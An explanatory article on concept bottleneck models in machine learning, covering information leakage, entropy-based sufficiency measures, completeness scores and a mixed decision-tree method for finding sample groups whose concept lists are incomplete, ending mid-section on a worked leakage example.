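# Finding the groups of samples that a model's concept-based explanations do not cover

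## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation describes why a machine-learning model produced an output, using properties of the input that people have names for. For example, if a model identifies the species of a bird in a photograph, the explanation might be that the bird has a yellow breast, a black crown and a short bill. An explanation in terms of pixels, or of the numbers inside a neural network, would be exact, but almost nobody could understand it. Each named property, such as "yellow breast", is a *concept*, and most datasets treat a concept as either present in an image or absent from it.

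Before a model can learn concepts, someone usually has to label them. These labels are called *concept annotations*. A person, or nowadays often a program, marks for each photograph whether the bird's breast is yellow, whether its crown is black, and so on. The list of concepts has to stay short, since reading ten thousand properties would help a user little more than reading the pixels. But a short list can leave out concepts needed to tell some species apart. Yellow breast, black crown and short bill may identify one species but leave two others indistinguishable, so the three concepts explain some predictions fully and others only in part. An average accuracy over all photographs does not show which birds have only partly explained predictions.

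### A model with concepts in the middle

The most direct way to get such explanations is to build the concepts into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this older idea the form that later work follows. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) applies two functions in sequence. The *concept predictor* g takes the input x and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The *label predictor* f takes those k numbers and returns the answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The k numbers are called a bottleneck because f receives only them and not x itself.

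The concept predictor is usually a large neural network that nobody can interpret. The label predictor can be small, often a single layer that gives each concept a weight, so that a user can follow the step from concepts to answer. The explanation therefore covers why these concept values lead to this species, but not why the network scored the breast as yellow. The design also lets a user overwrite a concept value and recompute the answer, which is called an *intervention*. In the medical example of Koh and colleagues, a model grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, and a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value.

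Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) assume that once the concept values are fixed, the input holds no further information about the answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, expresses this assumption as conditional independence. It adds that developers rarely know the complete set of relevant concepts in advance, so the assumption is often false to some degree. The field has still grown quickly, with two papers in the survey from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed works deal only with images, and many recent ones use language models or vision-language models to propose and label the concepts.

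Researchers also look for concepts in models trained without them. This post-hoc approach takes a finished *black-box model*, which goes straight from the input to the answer, and searches its internal activations for traces of a concept such as "yellow breast". A common tool is the *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the concept. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 on a bird-recognition network, and the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for a CBM. Even a more accurate probe would not show that the model uses the concept, because a concept that a probe can recover need not play any part in the prediction. A CBM computes its answer only from the concept values, so a user can change one and see how the answer responds. This test does not show whether the value labelled "yellow breast" actually represents a yellow breast, which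 is harder to establish.

### The birds

Koh and colleagues used bird photographs from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and has become the standard visual test for CBMs. Most studies use 112 concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape, and assign their values by species, so every photograph of a given species has the same 112 values.

That practice also goes back to Koh and colleagues. The original dataset has 312 attributes per image, and its annotations are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. To remove the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species (if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label) and kept only the concepts present in at least ten species.

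The remedy also makes some labels wrong for individual photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original per-image ones and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. They disagree because some concepts are not visible in a given photograph, some apply to only one sex or plumage and are outvoted, and some of the crowdworkers' labels are wrong. Their CBM scored 95% on the species-level concepts, so it must be inferring some of them from the species' overall appearance.

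The vote has a worse consequence for finding missing concepts, because it hides them. It gives each species its own combination of 112 values, so the "true" concepts determine the species in every photograph even when the list of concepts is incomplete. The incompleteness does show up with the per-image labels. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those labels alone classified 37.5% of the test photographs correctly. They treat this result as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label can't record degrees of evidence in an image.

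### Hard values, soft values and three ways to train

A concept predictor returns a score, which the model can convert into a probability, say 0.9 for "yellow breast". The developer can pass this probability to the label predictor as a *soft concept*, or pass a 1 as a *hard concept* because 0.9 is above a threshold, typically 0.5. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) uses this distinction to divide CBMs into hard and soft ones. Soft concepts preserve the degree of uncertainty and tend to improve the predictions, and Knab and colleagues find that they are clearly the more common choice in the literature.

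The two functions can also learn in different orders, and Koh and colleagues distinguish three. *Independent* training fits each function on the human annotations: g learns to get from photographs to annotated concepts, f learns to get from annotated concepts to species, and the two meet only at test time, when f receives the output of g in place of the annotations. In *sequential* training g comes first, in the same way, and f then learns from the values that g predicts, so that f can adapt to the systematic errors of g. *Joint* training adjusts both at once and minimises a single quantity:

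total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

The answer loss measures how far the predicted species are from the true ones, and the concept loss adds up the differences between predicted and annotated concept values. The developer sets the weight λ, which is a positive number. As λ approaches zero, the annotations stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle. Joint training approaches sequential training when λ grows very large.

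On CUB, Koh and colleagues (2020) set λ to 0.01, which gives concept loss one hundredth of the weight of answer loss. Their joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a black box. Letting the predicted concepts deviate a little from the annotations therefore lowered the error by about four percentage points. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same value for CUB and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on it. On the knee x-rays, 0.01 was too low. The predicted concepts drifted so far from the annotated ones that the model made slightly larger errors when Koh and colleagues gave it the true values. Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both still widely used and that neither is dominant.

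### Information leakage

Two photographs might show birds from different species. The concept list contains yellow breast, black crown and short bill, and both birds have all three, so their true concept values are identical. One bird also has faint streaks across its breast, which no concept on the list describes. Because the streaks make the breast look slightly less yellow, the concept predictor returns 0.6 for "yellow breast" on the streaked bird and 0.9 on the other. During training, the label predictor learns to associate values around 0.6 with the streaked bird's species and values around 0.9 with the other species, so it classifies both birds correctly. The explanation given is "yellow breast", but this is true of both birds, so it cannot be what distinguishes them.

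This is called *information leakage*, which means that soft concepts carry information about the answer beyond the true values of the concepts. If the model rounds both numbers to 1, the difference disappears and the label predictor can no longer distinguish the two species.

Joint training encourages leakage because the answer loss rewards any concept score that helps predict the species. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect in a network that computes each concept score from small patches of the image. When they added the answer loss to its training, a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

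Sequential training does not always prevent this, even though its concept predictor never sees the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using a subset of handwritten digits with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no fours or fives. They trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", froze it, and then trained a label predictor to tell odd from even using those two probabilities. Both concepts are absent from every image, so their true values are useless for the task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

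Mahinpei and colleagues explain leakage geometrically. A concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the network's boundary for that concept, so it encodes roughly where each image sits among the others, whether or not the concept has anything to do with the task. This mechanism is general, but the 69% figure comes from one toy task, and they note that the amount of leakage varies with architecture and training settings, so readers should not expect the same figure elsewhere.

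Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were positive. They gave a jointly trained CBM concepts for the signs of only two of the numbers. The CBM reached an AUC of 0.999 (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), whereas a network that received the true signs of those two numbers reached 0.875. The CBM did better because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

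Hard concepts prevent most of this leakage, but some information can still pass through zeros and ones. In the 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on the per-image bird labels and then fitted simple classifiers to its concept scores. The classifiers identified the right species in 57% of the photographs from the soft scores and in 52% from the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. Both figures are well above the 37.5% that the annotations themselves support. Part of the difference may be legitimate visual evidence that the crowdworkers' annotations missed. Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always harmful, but it makes concept values an unreliable guide to why a model made a prediction.

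### Decision trees, entropy and information gain

The label predictor can be a *decision tree*, which classifies a sample by a chain of yes-or-no tests. The first test might be "yellow breast?". Birds that pass go on to "black crown?", and birds that fail go on to some other test, until no tests remain. The chain of tests that a bird goes through is its *decision path*, and the group of birds at the end of a path is a *leaf*. The tree gives every bird in a leaf the same answer, normally the most common species among the training birds in that leaf. Classifying the data this way also sorts it into groups, each with a description in terms of concepts.

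To grow a tree, an algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is *entropy*, the uncertainty about the answer in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the share of each. For a fair coin, both shares are ½ and the logarithm of ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. A leaf that holds equal numbers of two species is in the position of the fair coin.

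*Information gain* is the drop in entropy when a test splits a group s into two parts, s₁ and s₂, each weighted by its share of the samples:

IG = H(s) − [ |s₁|/|s| × H(s₁) + |s₂|/|s| × H(s₂) ]

A set of eight birds, four from each of two species, has an entropy of 1 bit. A test on bill length splits them into two groups of four, one with three birds of the first species and one of the second, and the other with one of the first and three of the second. Each group has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, so the information gain is about 0.19 bits. The gain would be 1 bit if the test separated the species completely, and zero if it left both groups evenly mixed.

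At each point the algorithm chooses the test with the largest gain. It stops when a group contains only one species, when no test produces a gain, or when a further split would leave too few samples in a leaf. Ragkousis and Parbhoo set a minimum leaf size to keep the tree from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

The birds with yellow-breast values of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same result on every test in a tree built on hard concepts, so they land in the same leaf however deep the tree grows. A test on the soft value, such as "yellow breast above 0.75?", sends them to different leaves. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the information gain of such a split to measure leakage within a group.

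## Why can the same concepts suffice for one group and not for another?

A pathologist who examines a biopsy can record concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks, and a model can use these concepts to recommend a treatment. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that once the cancer has spread, the right treatment also depends on the rest of the body, which no concept from a local biopsy describes. The same concepts may therefore be enough to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer has stayed in one place, but not for those whose cancer has spread.

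### How much uncertainty the concepts leave

The *conditional entropy* H(y | c) measures how uncertain the answer y remains for someone who knows the true value of every concept c. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the samples by their concept values, computes the entropy of the answers within each combination of values, and takes a weighted average:

H(y | c) = Σ (share of samples with values v) × H(y among those samples)

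The concepts are *sufficient* for a group if H(y | c), calculated on that group's samples alone, is zero. This value is rarely exactly zero in real data, so a claim of sufficiency needs a stated tolerance, such as 0.1 bits, or 2% of samples misclassified by the best rule for predicting y from c.

Suppose a dataset has 200 samples, one concept c and three classes, P, Q and R. The concept is present (c = 1) in 100 samples, all of which belong to P, and absent (c = 0) in the other 100, of which 50 belong to Q and 50 to R. Where the concept is present, the remaining uncertainty about the class is 0 bits, and a rule that predicts P is always right. Where it is absent, Q and R are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit and no rule based on c can be right more than half the time. Over all 200 samples, H(y | c) is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits and the best accuracy is 75%, but neither average is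 accurate for either group.

Mahinpei and colleagues used a toy task with the same structure, in which the model predicts whether at least two of three numbers are positive but the concepts give the signs of only two. If those signs agree, they determine the answer, and if they differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number. When each number is as likely to be positive as negative, half the samples have 0 bits of uncertainty and half have 1 bit, so the best accuracy is again 75%. The soft CBM in that experiment exceeded this limit through leakage, which is why the definition has to use the concepts' true values.

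H(y | c) is hard to measure on real data because there are too few samples. The 112 bird concepts allow 2¹¹² combinations, about 5 × 10³³, far more than the number of photographs in CUB. If almost every photograph had its own combination, almost every combination would contain a single answer, and the measured entropy would be near zero even if the concept values were random. An analyst therefore has to use larger groups that share the values of only a few concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the leaves of a decision tree and condition only on the concepts along the path to each leaf, because those are the concepts whose values all samples in the leaf share.

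### The completeness score and its baseline

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that works with accuracy instead of entropy:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the full model's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy attainable from the concept scores alone. To find A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a function that maps the concept scores back into one of the model's hidden layers, then run the rest of the model to get its answer. The score is 1 if the concept scores alone are enough to match the full model's accuracy, and 0 if they do no better than random guessing.

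In the 200-sample example, suppose that the full model sees the whole input and is always right. The score then depends on what counts as chance:

| Baseline | All 200 samples | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess one of the three classes at random | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always answer P, the commonest class | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |
| Guess among the classes that occur in the group | 0.625 | undefined | 0 |

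For all 200 samples with three-way guessing as the baseline, the calculation is (0.75 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.625. Entries are undefined where the baseline is always right, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The group with c = 0 can score 0, 0.25 or 0.5 on the same data, depending on the baseline. A score of 0.25 is defensible because c = 0 rules out P, and a score of 0 is defensible because c is constant within the group and cannot help distinguish Q from R. The baseline that gives 0 is the most useful for locating missing concepts, because it measures only what is still undecided inside the group. A completeness score is hard to interpret without its baseline, and comparing scores between groups is even riskier if the groups have different mixes of classes.

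The completeness score also depends on its denominator, the full model's accuracy above the baseline. If someone had assigned the labels Q and R by tossing a coin, the full model would also be right only half the time in the group with c = 0. With three-way guessing as the baseline, the score would then be 1 in both groups, although H(y | c) would still be 1 bit where c = 0. Because the score compares the concepts with a particular model, a group can look complete merely because the model also fails there.

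### Seven causes that look alike

A model that keeps confusing Q with R in one group may lack a concept, but six other causes produce similar errors. Each test below changes only one thing about the group.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The concept predictor errs | Give the label predictor annotated concept values in place of predicted ones | Accuracy recovers |
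| The label predictor is too simple | Fit a flexible predictor, such as a deep tree, to the same annotated values | Accuracy on new samples rises |
| Annotations are wrong | Have several people label the same photographs again | Their majority corrects scattered values, and the corrected values separate the classes |
| Species-level annotations do not fit the photograph | Have several people label each photograph without knowing the species | They agree with one another and contradict the recorded value |
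| A concept is too coarse | Record an existing concept on a finer scale | The finer values separate the classes |
| A concept is missing | Annotate a new property | Only the new property separates the classes |
| Labels are random given any concept | Have experts assign the answer again, with all the information they want | The experts disagree, or their answers do not match the recorded ones |

Errors caused by an overly simple label predictor are easy to mistake for errors caused by an incomplete list of concepts. Suppose a bird belongs to species P if it has a crest or a white throat, but not both. The two concepts determine the label, so H(y | c) is zero. But a linear predictor, which adds up weighted concepts and compares the sum with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right.

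Parisini and colleagues created both problems, missing concepts and a label predictor that is too simple, in the same three synthetic datasets. They trained label predictors on the true concept values. Removing concepts lowered accuracy from 100% to between 66% and 79%. When they kept every concept but added non-linear terms to the rule that determines the labels, a linear predictor's accuracy fell from 100% to between 69% and 86%. These ranges overlap, so accuracy alone would not identify the cause. Measuring leakage would not identify it either, because leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons after they removed concepts and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was too simple. A more flexible predictor distinguishes the two problems because it can learn a non-linear rule but cannot restore a missing concept.

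Testing the concept predictor by substituting correct concept values is more reliable when the label predictor was trained on the annotations. A label predictor trained on soft concepts may have adapted to their quirks, and correct values can then make its answers worse, as Koh and colleagues found on knee x-rays. The test also needs annotations that describe the individual photograph, because substituting species-level values will correct almost any error, whatever its cause.

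Wrong annotations can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) added noise to the training labels. On CUB, 10% noise lowered accuracy by 16.6% and 30% noise lowered it by 51%. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, 30% noise lowered accuracy by only 9.4%. Noise in the concept annotations alone lowered accuracy almost as much as noise in both the concepts and the answers.

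Random annotation errors also leave a different pattern from a missing concept. If an annotator flips c in 10% of the 200 samples, the samples marked c = 1 are 90 from P, 5 from Q and 5 from R. Their entropy rises from 0 to about 0.57 bits, and that of the samples marked c = 0 rises from 1 to about 1.37 bits. The errors raise the entropy of both groups, whereas a missing concept can leave one group's entropy at 0. This difference is only a hint, because annotators may also make most of their mistakes on one kind of sample.

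Species-level annotation instead lowers the measured uncertainty to zero. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats CUB as complete because its 112 concepts predict the species perfectly, and AwA2 as complete because each animal class has its own profile of 85 concepts. To study incomplete concept lists, it cuts them to 22 concepts for CUB and 9 for AwA2. This creates a known gap to test methods on, but it does not show whether the original 112 concepts suffice for what is visible in a photograph. The low accuracy that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from per-image labels gives some reason to doubt that they do.

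Removing concepts also shows how misleading an average can be. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from CUB, the accuracy of predicting species from the true concept values dropped from 100% to 83.6%. The perfect starting score suggests that the concepts were labeled by species, so that all photographs of a species share the same values. If so, a given label predictor gets either all of a species' photographs right or all of them wrong. An accuracy of 83.6% would then mean that about five sixths of the photographs show species that the predictor always identifies from the remaining concepts, and the rest show species that it never identifies.

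Coarse and missing concepts have the same effect on H(y | c) and differ only in how they are repaired. If Q has a slightly longer bill than R, and the list records only whether the bill is longer than the head, measuring the bill is enough to tell them apart. If the birds differ in their song instead, refining an existing concept will not help. In practice, whether a concept counts as coarse or missing depends on how the list is worded.

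Randomness in the labels is the hardest cause to establish. A useful first check is to train a black-box model on the group and test it on new samples. If the model predicts Q and R well, the input contains information that the recorded concepts lack, although this may be something undesirable, such as the background of the photograph. If it fails, the labels may be random, but the group may also be too small to learn from, or the relevant information may lie outside the input. In the biopsy example, a black box given only the biopsy may fail on patients whose cancer has spread, even though a body scan could determine their treatment. This is why the table specifies experts who can consult whatever they want.

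### Measured gaps between groups

Researchers have measured unequal explanation quality most directly for explanations based on input features, such as age or education, rather than concepts. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained black-box models on four tabular datasets about people, covering income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and repeat offending. They then fitted simple models to approximate the black boxes and compared *fidelity*, how closely the simple models reproduce the black boxes' outputs, between groups defined by sex or race.

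Their headline result is that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for the worst-off group. The 21% figure comes from the bar-exam data, with groups defined by race, where a neural network was explained using LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around each prediction. The 7% appears to refer to AUROC, another name for AUC, on which the largest LIME gap between groups was 6.6%. Measured by accuracy, the LIME gap between men and women on the income data was 20.6%. Many other gaps were below 3%, particularly when the black box was a logistic regression, so the large figures are extremes. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

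These figures do not carry over to concepts, because fidelity compares an explanation with the model's output, whereas sufficiency compares the concepts with the true answer. Tables of personal data also differ from sets of photographs. However, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gaps between groups in LIME explanations grew as they allowed fewer features. This finding is relevant to concept-based explanations because a short list of concepts imposes a similar restriction.

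Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, independently found group differences in explanation quality, using six explanation methods on three datasets. They also measured whether similar samples receive similar explanations and how many features an explanation needs. Disparities were more likely when the black-box model was complex and non-linear, and were most prominent in fidelity and the number of features. The number of features corresponds to the length of a concept list, which may also need to be longer for one group than for another.

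Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of the gap in explanation quality between groups by simulating data from known rules. In one simulation the answer depended on two variables and they withheld one from the model, which is the closest analogue in this work to a missing concept. Omitting a variable that influenced the answer widened the gap, more so for neural networks than for linear models. The same was true on real income data.

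They found a similar effect when the relation between a variable and the answer differed between groups. They call this "concept shift", where "concept" means that relation rather than a human-named property. The same thing can happen with named concepts. Suppose that a crest means species P and no crest means species Q among adult birds, while the reverse is true among juveniles. Within each age group the crest determines the species, so H(y | c) is 0 bits. If the two age groups are equally large and each is evenly divided between the species, H(y | c) for the pooled data is 1 bit, because a bird is equally likely to be P or Q whether or not it has a crest. The crest is sufficient within each age group but useless to a label predictor that is not given the bird's age, so the missing concept is group membership itself.

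### Sufficient sets of concepts, class by class

In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how few concepts their model of the same name needs for each class. They can do this because the model fills in concepts that nobody has supplied. It estimates each concept along with its uncertainty, then adjusts the uncertain estimates using learned relations between concepts. For example, if one concept implies another and the first is clearly present, the model raises its estimate of the second.

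For each bird species, Sui and colleagues start from an empty set and add one concept at a time. The model keeps its own predictions for the chosen concepts, treats all the others as unknown, and reconstructs them before it predicts the species. The search stops adding concepts when accuracy on the species and F1 on the concepts (a score that balances missed concepts against false alarms) both at least match the full model's. It then removes any concept that isn't needed to keep both scores at that level. They call the result a *sufficient* set.

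Such sets were found for 166 of the 200 bird species, with an average of 8.42 of the 112 concepts. A single concept was enough for the northern fulmar (a hooked seabird bill) and for the California gull (a white forehead), while the scissor-tailed flycatcher needed 28. A single list for all the bird species had to contain 99 concepts to meet the same standard. In a dataset of white blood cells with 24 concepts, the set for neutrophils had three and the set for lymphocytes had eleven.

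A subset of concepts is "sufficient" here if the model does as well with it as with the full list, even if those concepts don't determine the answer. If the full model identified only 60% of a species' photographs, a subset that also achieved 60% could qualify. The search for a species' subset uses only photographs of that species, so it doesn't count albatrosses that the model mistakes for fulmars. Albatrosses also have hooked bills, so the two birds can't be distinguished by that concept alone, even when its value is correct.

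Sui and colleagues tested the chosen sets on new photographs of all species, this time supplying the true values of the selected concepts. The balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the species itself and on all other birds, was 97.38%. With 200 species, however, a set can score high on this measure and still make many mistakes. If a set identified every fulmar but also mistook every bird of five other species for a fulmar, its balanced accuracy would still be almost 99%, assuming equal numbers of photographs per species.

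The 34 species without a sufficient set do not necessarily lack concepts. The search had about six validation photographs per species, so one or two photographs could decide the outcome. A set could also fail because it did not reconstruct the other concepts well enough, even if it identified the species. Under the standard CUB labels, which Sui and colleagues say they follow, the full list of true concept values already distinguishes every species. The sets are better evidence of how many concepts this model needs for each species than of where the concept list is incomplete.

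## How can a decision tree find the groups that lack concepts?

A label predictor that does better with soft concepts than with hard ones must be using information in the soft values that the zeros and ones lack. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues recommended treating such a difference as a sign of a problem with the concepts. The concepts may have little to do with the task, in which case the developer should look for others. Or they may be relevant but too crude, in which case an expert may be able to refine them. But the comparison gives one result for the whole dataset, so it does not identify the birds that need another concept.

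Ragkousis and Parbhoo (preprint, October 2024) make the comparison separately in each leaf of a decision tree. Suppose a tree has divided the birds as far as it can using hard concepts, and one leaf still contains two species. If a test on a soft concept can separate them, even partly, the concept predictor's output contains information about the species that the annotations on that path do not. The *mixed CBM* built on this idea uses hard concepts for the main tree and allows soft ones only where hard concepts cannot divide the samples further.

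### Why two separate trees cannot be compared

A simpler plan would be to grow one tree on hard concepts and another on soft concepts, then look for where the soft tree splits further. The two trees did not match when Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried this on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with measured shapes, using concepts such as "very long" and "thick".

The two trees diverge from the first test, even if both use the same concept there. The hard tree separates the digits annotated as very long from the rest. The soft tree uses whichever threshold on the probability of "very long" gives the largest gain, perhaps 0.2 or 0.8, so some digits end up on the other side. The algorithm then chooses the best test for different groups of digits in each tree, and may well choose different concepts. A few levels down, no leaf of the soft tree has a counterpart in the hard tree. An analyst can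 see that the soft tree is more accurate but can't tell which of its tests depend on leakage, because almost every test divides the digits slightly differently from any hard test.

The mixed CBM gets around this by making the hard tree the trunk of the soft one.

### Growing the mixed tree

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train the concept predictor on the annotations.
2. Grow a decision tree from the annotated concept values to the answers, with a minimum number of samples per leaf. This is the *global tree*.
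3. Calibrate the concept predictor's probabilities.
4. For each leaf of the global tree, collect the training samples that end up there. Give every sample its soft value for the concepts tested on the path to that leaf, and its annotated 0 or 1 for all other concepts.
5. Grow a new tree on those samples, a *sub-tree*, with the same minimum leaf size. If it cannot make a split, leave the leaf as it was.
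6. Attach the sub-trees to the global tree, if the result is small enough to read.

If the path to a leaf tests "yellow breast" and "black crown", the streaked bird and its lookalike both reach that leaf. The sub-tree can then separate them using their soft values for those two concepts.

The global tree learns from annotations, not from predicted values, so its tests cannot adapt to peculiarities of the concept predictor. Rounding the predicted values would be a weaker safeguard. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the distribution of digit images than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction. This is reasonable for a tree grown on annotations, because the tree never receives a predicted value during training.

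The sub-trees have the same minimum leaf size as the global tree for a similar reason. If the global tree had to keep 50 samples in every leaf and the sub-trees only 10, a sub-tree could split a leaf of 80 on a hard concept just because its limit was looser. With equal limits, any hard test that the global tree could not make in a leaf is also unavailable for the sub-tree's first split, so that split has to use a soft value. Later splits can use hard concepts again, because a concept that was useless in the whole leaf may be informative in part of it.

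The sub-tree can use soft values only for concepts on the path, because otherwise the measured leakage would include information from the concept list. Every bird in the leaf has the same hard value for a path concept, so if the soft value helps to distinguish the birds, it must contain information beyond the hard value. For other concepts, the hard values can differ within the leaf. Suppose that "crest" is not on the path, and 20 of the 100 birds in the leaf have one. A soft value for "crest" would mostly indicate which birds those are, which the annotations already record.

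With this choice, leakage through concepts off the path goes unnoticed. In the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, both concepts were absent from every image, so a tree on hard concepts could not make any splits. The whole dataset would be a single leaf with an empty path, and no concept would get a soft value. A mixed CBM would therefore show no leakage, even though the experiment became well known for demonstrating it. An analyst would still see that something was wrong, because odd and even digits would be evenly mixed in that one leaf.

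### From training to new photographs

A new photograph has no concept annotations, so the model uses predicted concept values throughout. It rounds them to find the right leaf of the global tree, then applies that leaf's sub-tree, if there is one, to the unrounded values.

This difference between training and use makes some thresholds useless. During training, a bird goes down the "yellow breast" branch if its annotation is 1, even if the concept predictor gives it only 0.3, so the sub-tree might find that a threshold of 0.4 separates two species very well. But if the model rounds at 0.5, a new bird with a value of 0.3 goes down the other branch. Every new bird that reaches the sub-tree has a value of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 separates none of them. A soft split on a concept is therefore useful on new data only if its threshold is above 0.5 when the path requires the concept to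 be present, or below 0.5 when the path requires it to be absent.

### What calibration changes

Neural networks are often overconfident, with too many probabilities close to 0 or 1. Calibration is meant to correct this, so that among all photographs with a value of 0.7 for "yellow breast", about 70% actually have that annotation. For a yes-or-no concept, Ragkousis and Parbhoo use *Platt scaling*, which converts the network's raw score z into a probability

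p = σ(a·z + b)

where σ is a curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants fitted to data. For concepts that exclude one another, such as small, medium and large length, they use *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities.

They call calibration crucial for the interpretability of the sub-trees, and for yes-or-no concepts it affects little else. Platt scaling keeps the photographs in the same order as long as a is positive, and a tree uses only that order. So for any threshold after calibration, some threshold before it picks out the same group with the same information gain. Only the number in the rule changes. A reader can understand "yellow breast above 0.7" as a statement about confidence, while the uncalibrated equivalent might be "above 0.98". Temperature scaling can change the order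 when a concept group has three or more options, so the sub-trees themselves may then differ.

Even a calibrated value needs careful interpretation inside a leaf, because calibration holds for all photographs taken together. Where the path requires a yellow breast, every training bird in the leaf has that annotation, including those with a value of 0.7. If one species there keeps getting lower values than another, some feature of its appearance lowers the network's confidence, and that feature may be the one missing from the concept list.

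### The joint variant and the computing cost

In the version described so far, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo call MCBM-Seq, the concept predictor is never trained on the species labels. Their other version, MCBM-Joint, is a tool for analysing joint CBMs. It trains the concept predictor further on the joint loss, with a single linear layer as label predictor, and then replaces that layer with the tree. The global tree stays the same because it depends only on the annotations, but the sub-trees use the joint model's concept values.

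Ragkousis and Parbhoo do not calibrate those values, because after joint training they no longer measure how confident the network is that a concept is present. Rescaling them would only make them look like measures of confidence. In a joint sub-tree, the rule "yellow breast above 0.7" still divides the birds, but its wording does not reliably describe the feature that separates them.

However, a joint sub-tree can often divide a leaf that the sequential version does not. Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe using the three trees in order, with a user turning to the joint values when neither the hard concepts nor the sequential ones can identify a bird. A leaf that only the joint version can divide is also informative for someone looking for missing concepts, because it suggests that the photographs contain something that distinguishes the species but is not reflected in the network's ordinary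 uncertainty about the path concepts.

The trees are cheap. According to Ragkousis and Parbhoo, growing a tree with m concepts and n samples takes time of the order of m × n × log₂ n. Leaf i passes its nᵢ samples to its own sub-tree, and these numbers add up to n, so

Σ m × nᵢ × log₂ nᵢ ≤ m × n × log₂ n

Building all the sub-trees therefore takes at most about as long as building the global tree. Training the neural network takes far longer, but the sequential version does it only once. The joint version needs extra training, which for the bird photographs meant 100 more passes through the data after the original 300.

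### Measuring leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo express leakage as a quantity in bits, where y is the answer, ĉ the soft concepts and c the hard ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy defined earlier, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the soft values as well.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate both terms inside a leaf s of the global tree. The entropy of the answers in the leaf stands in for the first term:

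H(y | c) ≈ H(s)

The sub-tree then splits the leaf into s₁ and s₂ by a threshold on one soft concept. The average entropy of the two parts stands in for the second term:

H(y | ĉ, c) ≈ |s₁|/|s| × H(s₁) + |s₂|/|s| × H(s₂)

The difference between the two is exactly the information gain of the split. This gain measures leakage only because the tree uses the hard concepts first. In an ordinary tree on soft concepts, the gain would also include what the hard concept could have contributed.

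Suppose that a leaf contains 100 birds, 50 of species Q and 50 of species R. All have yellow breasts, but Q is the streaked species and tends to get lower soft values. The sub-tree splits the leaf at 0.7:

| | Birds | Q | R | Entropy (bits) | Correct if the commoner species is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaf | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Yellow breast below 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0.81 | 45 |
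| Yellow breast 0.7 or above | 40 | 5 | 35 | 0.54 | 35 |

The average entropy after the split is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bits. The gain is therefore about 0.30 bits, and accuracy in the leaf rises from 50% to 80%.

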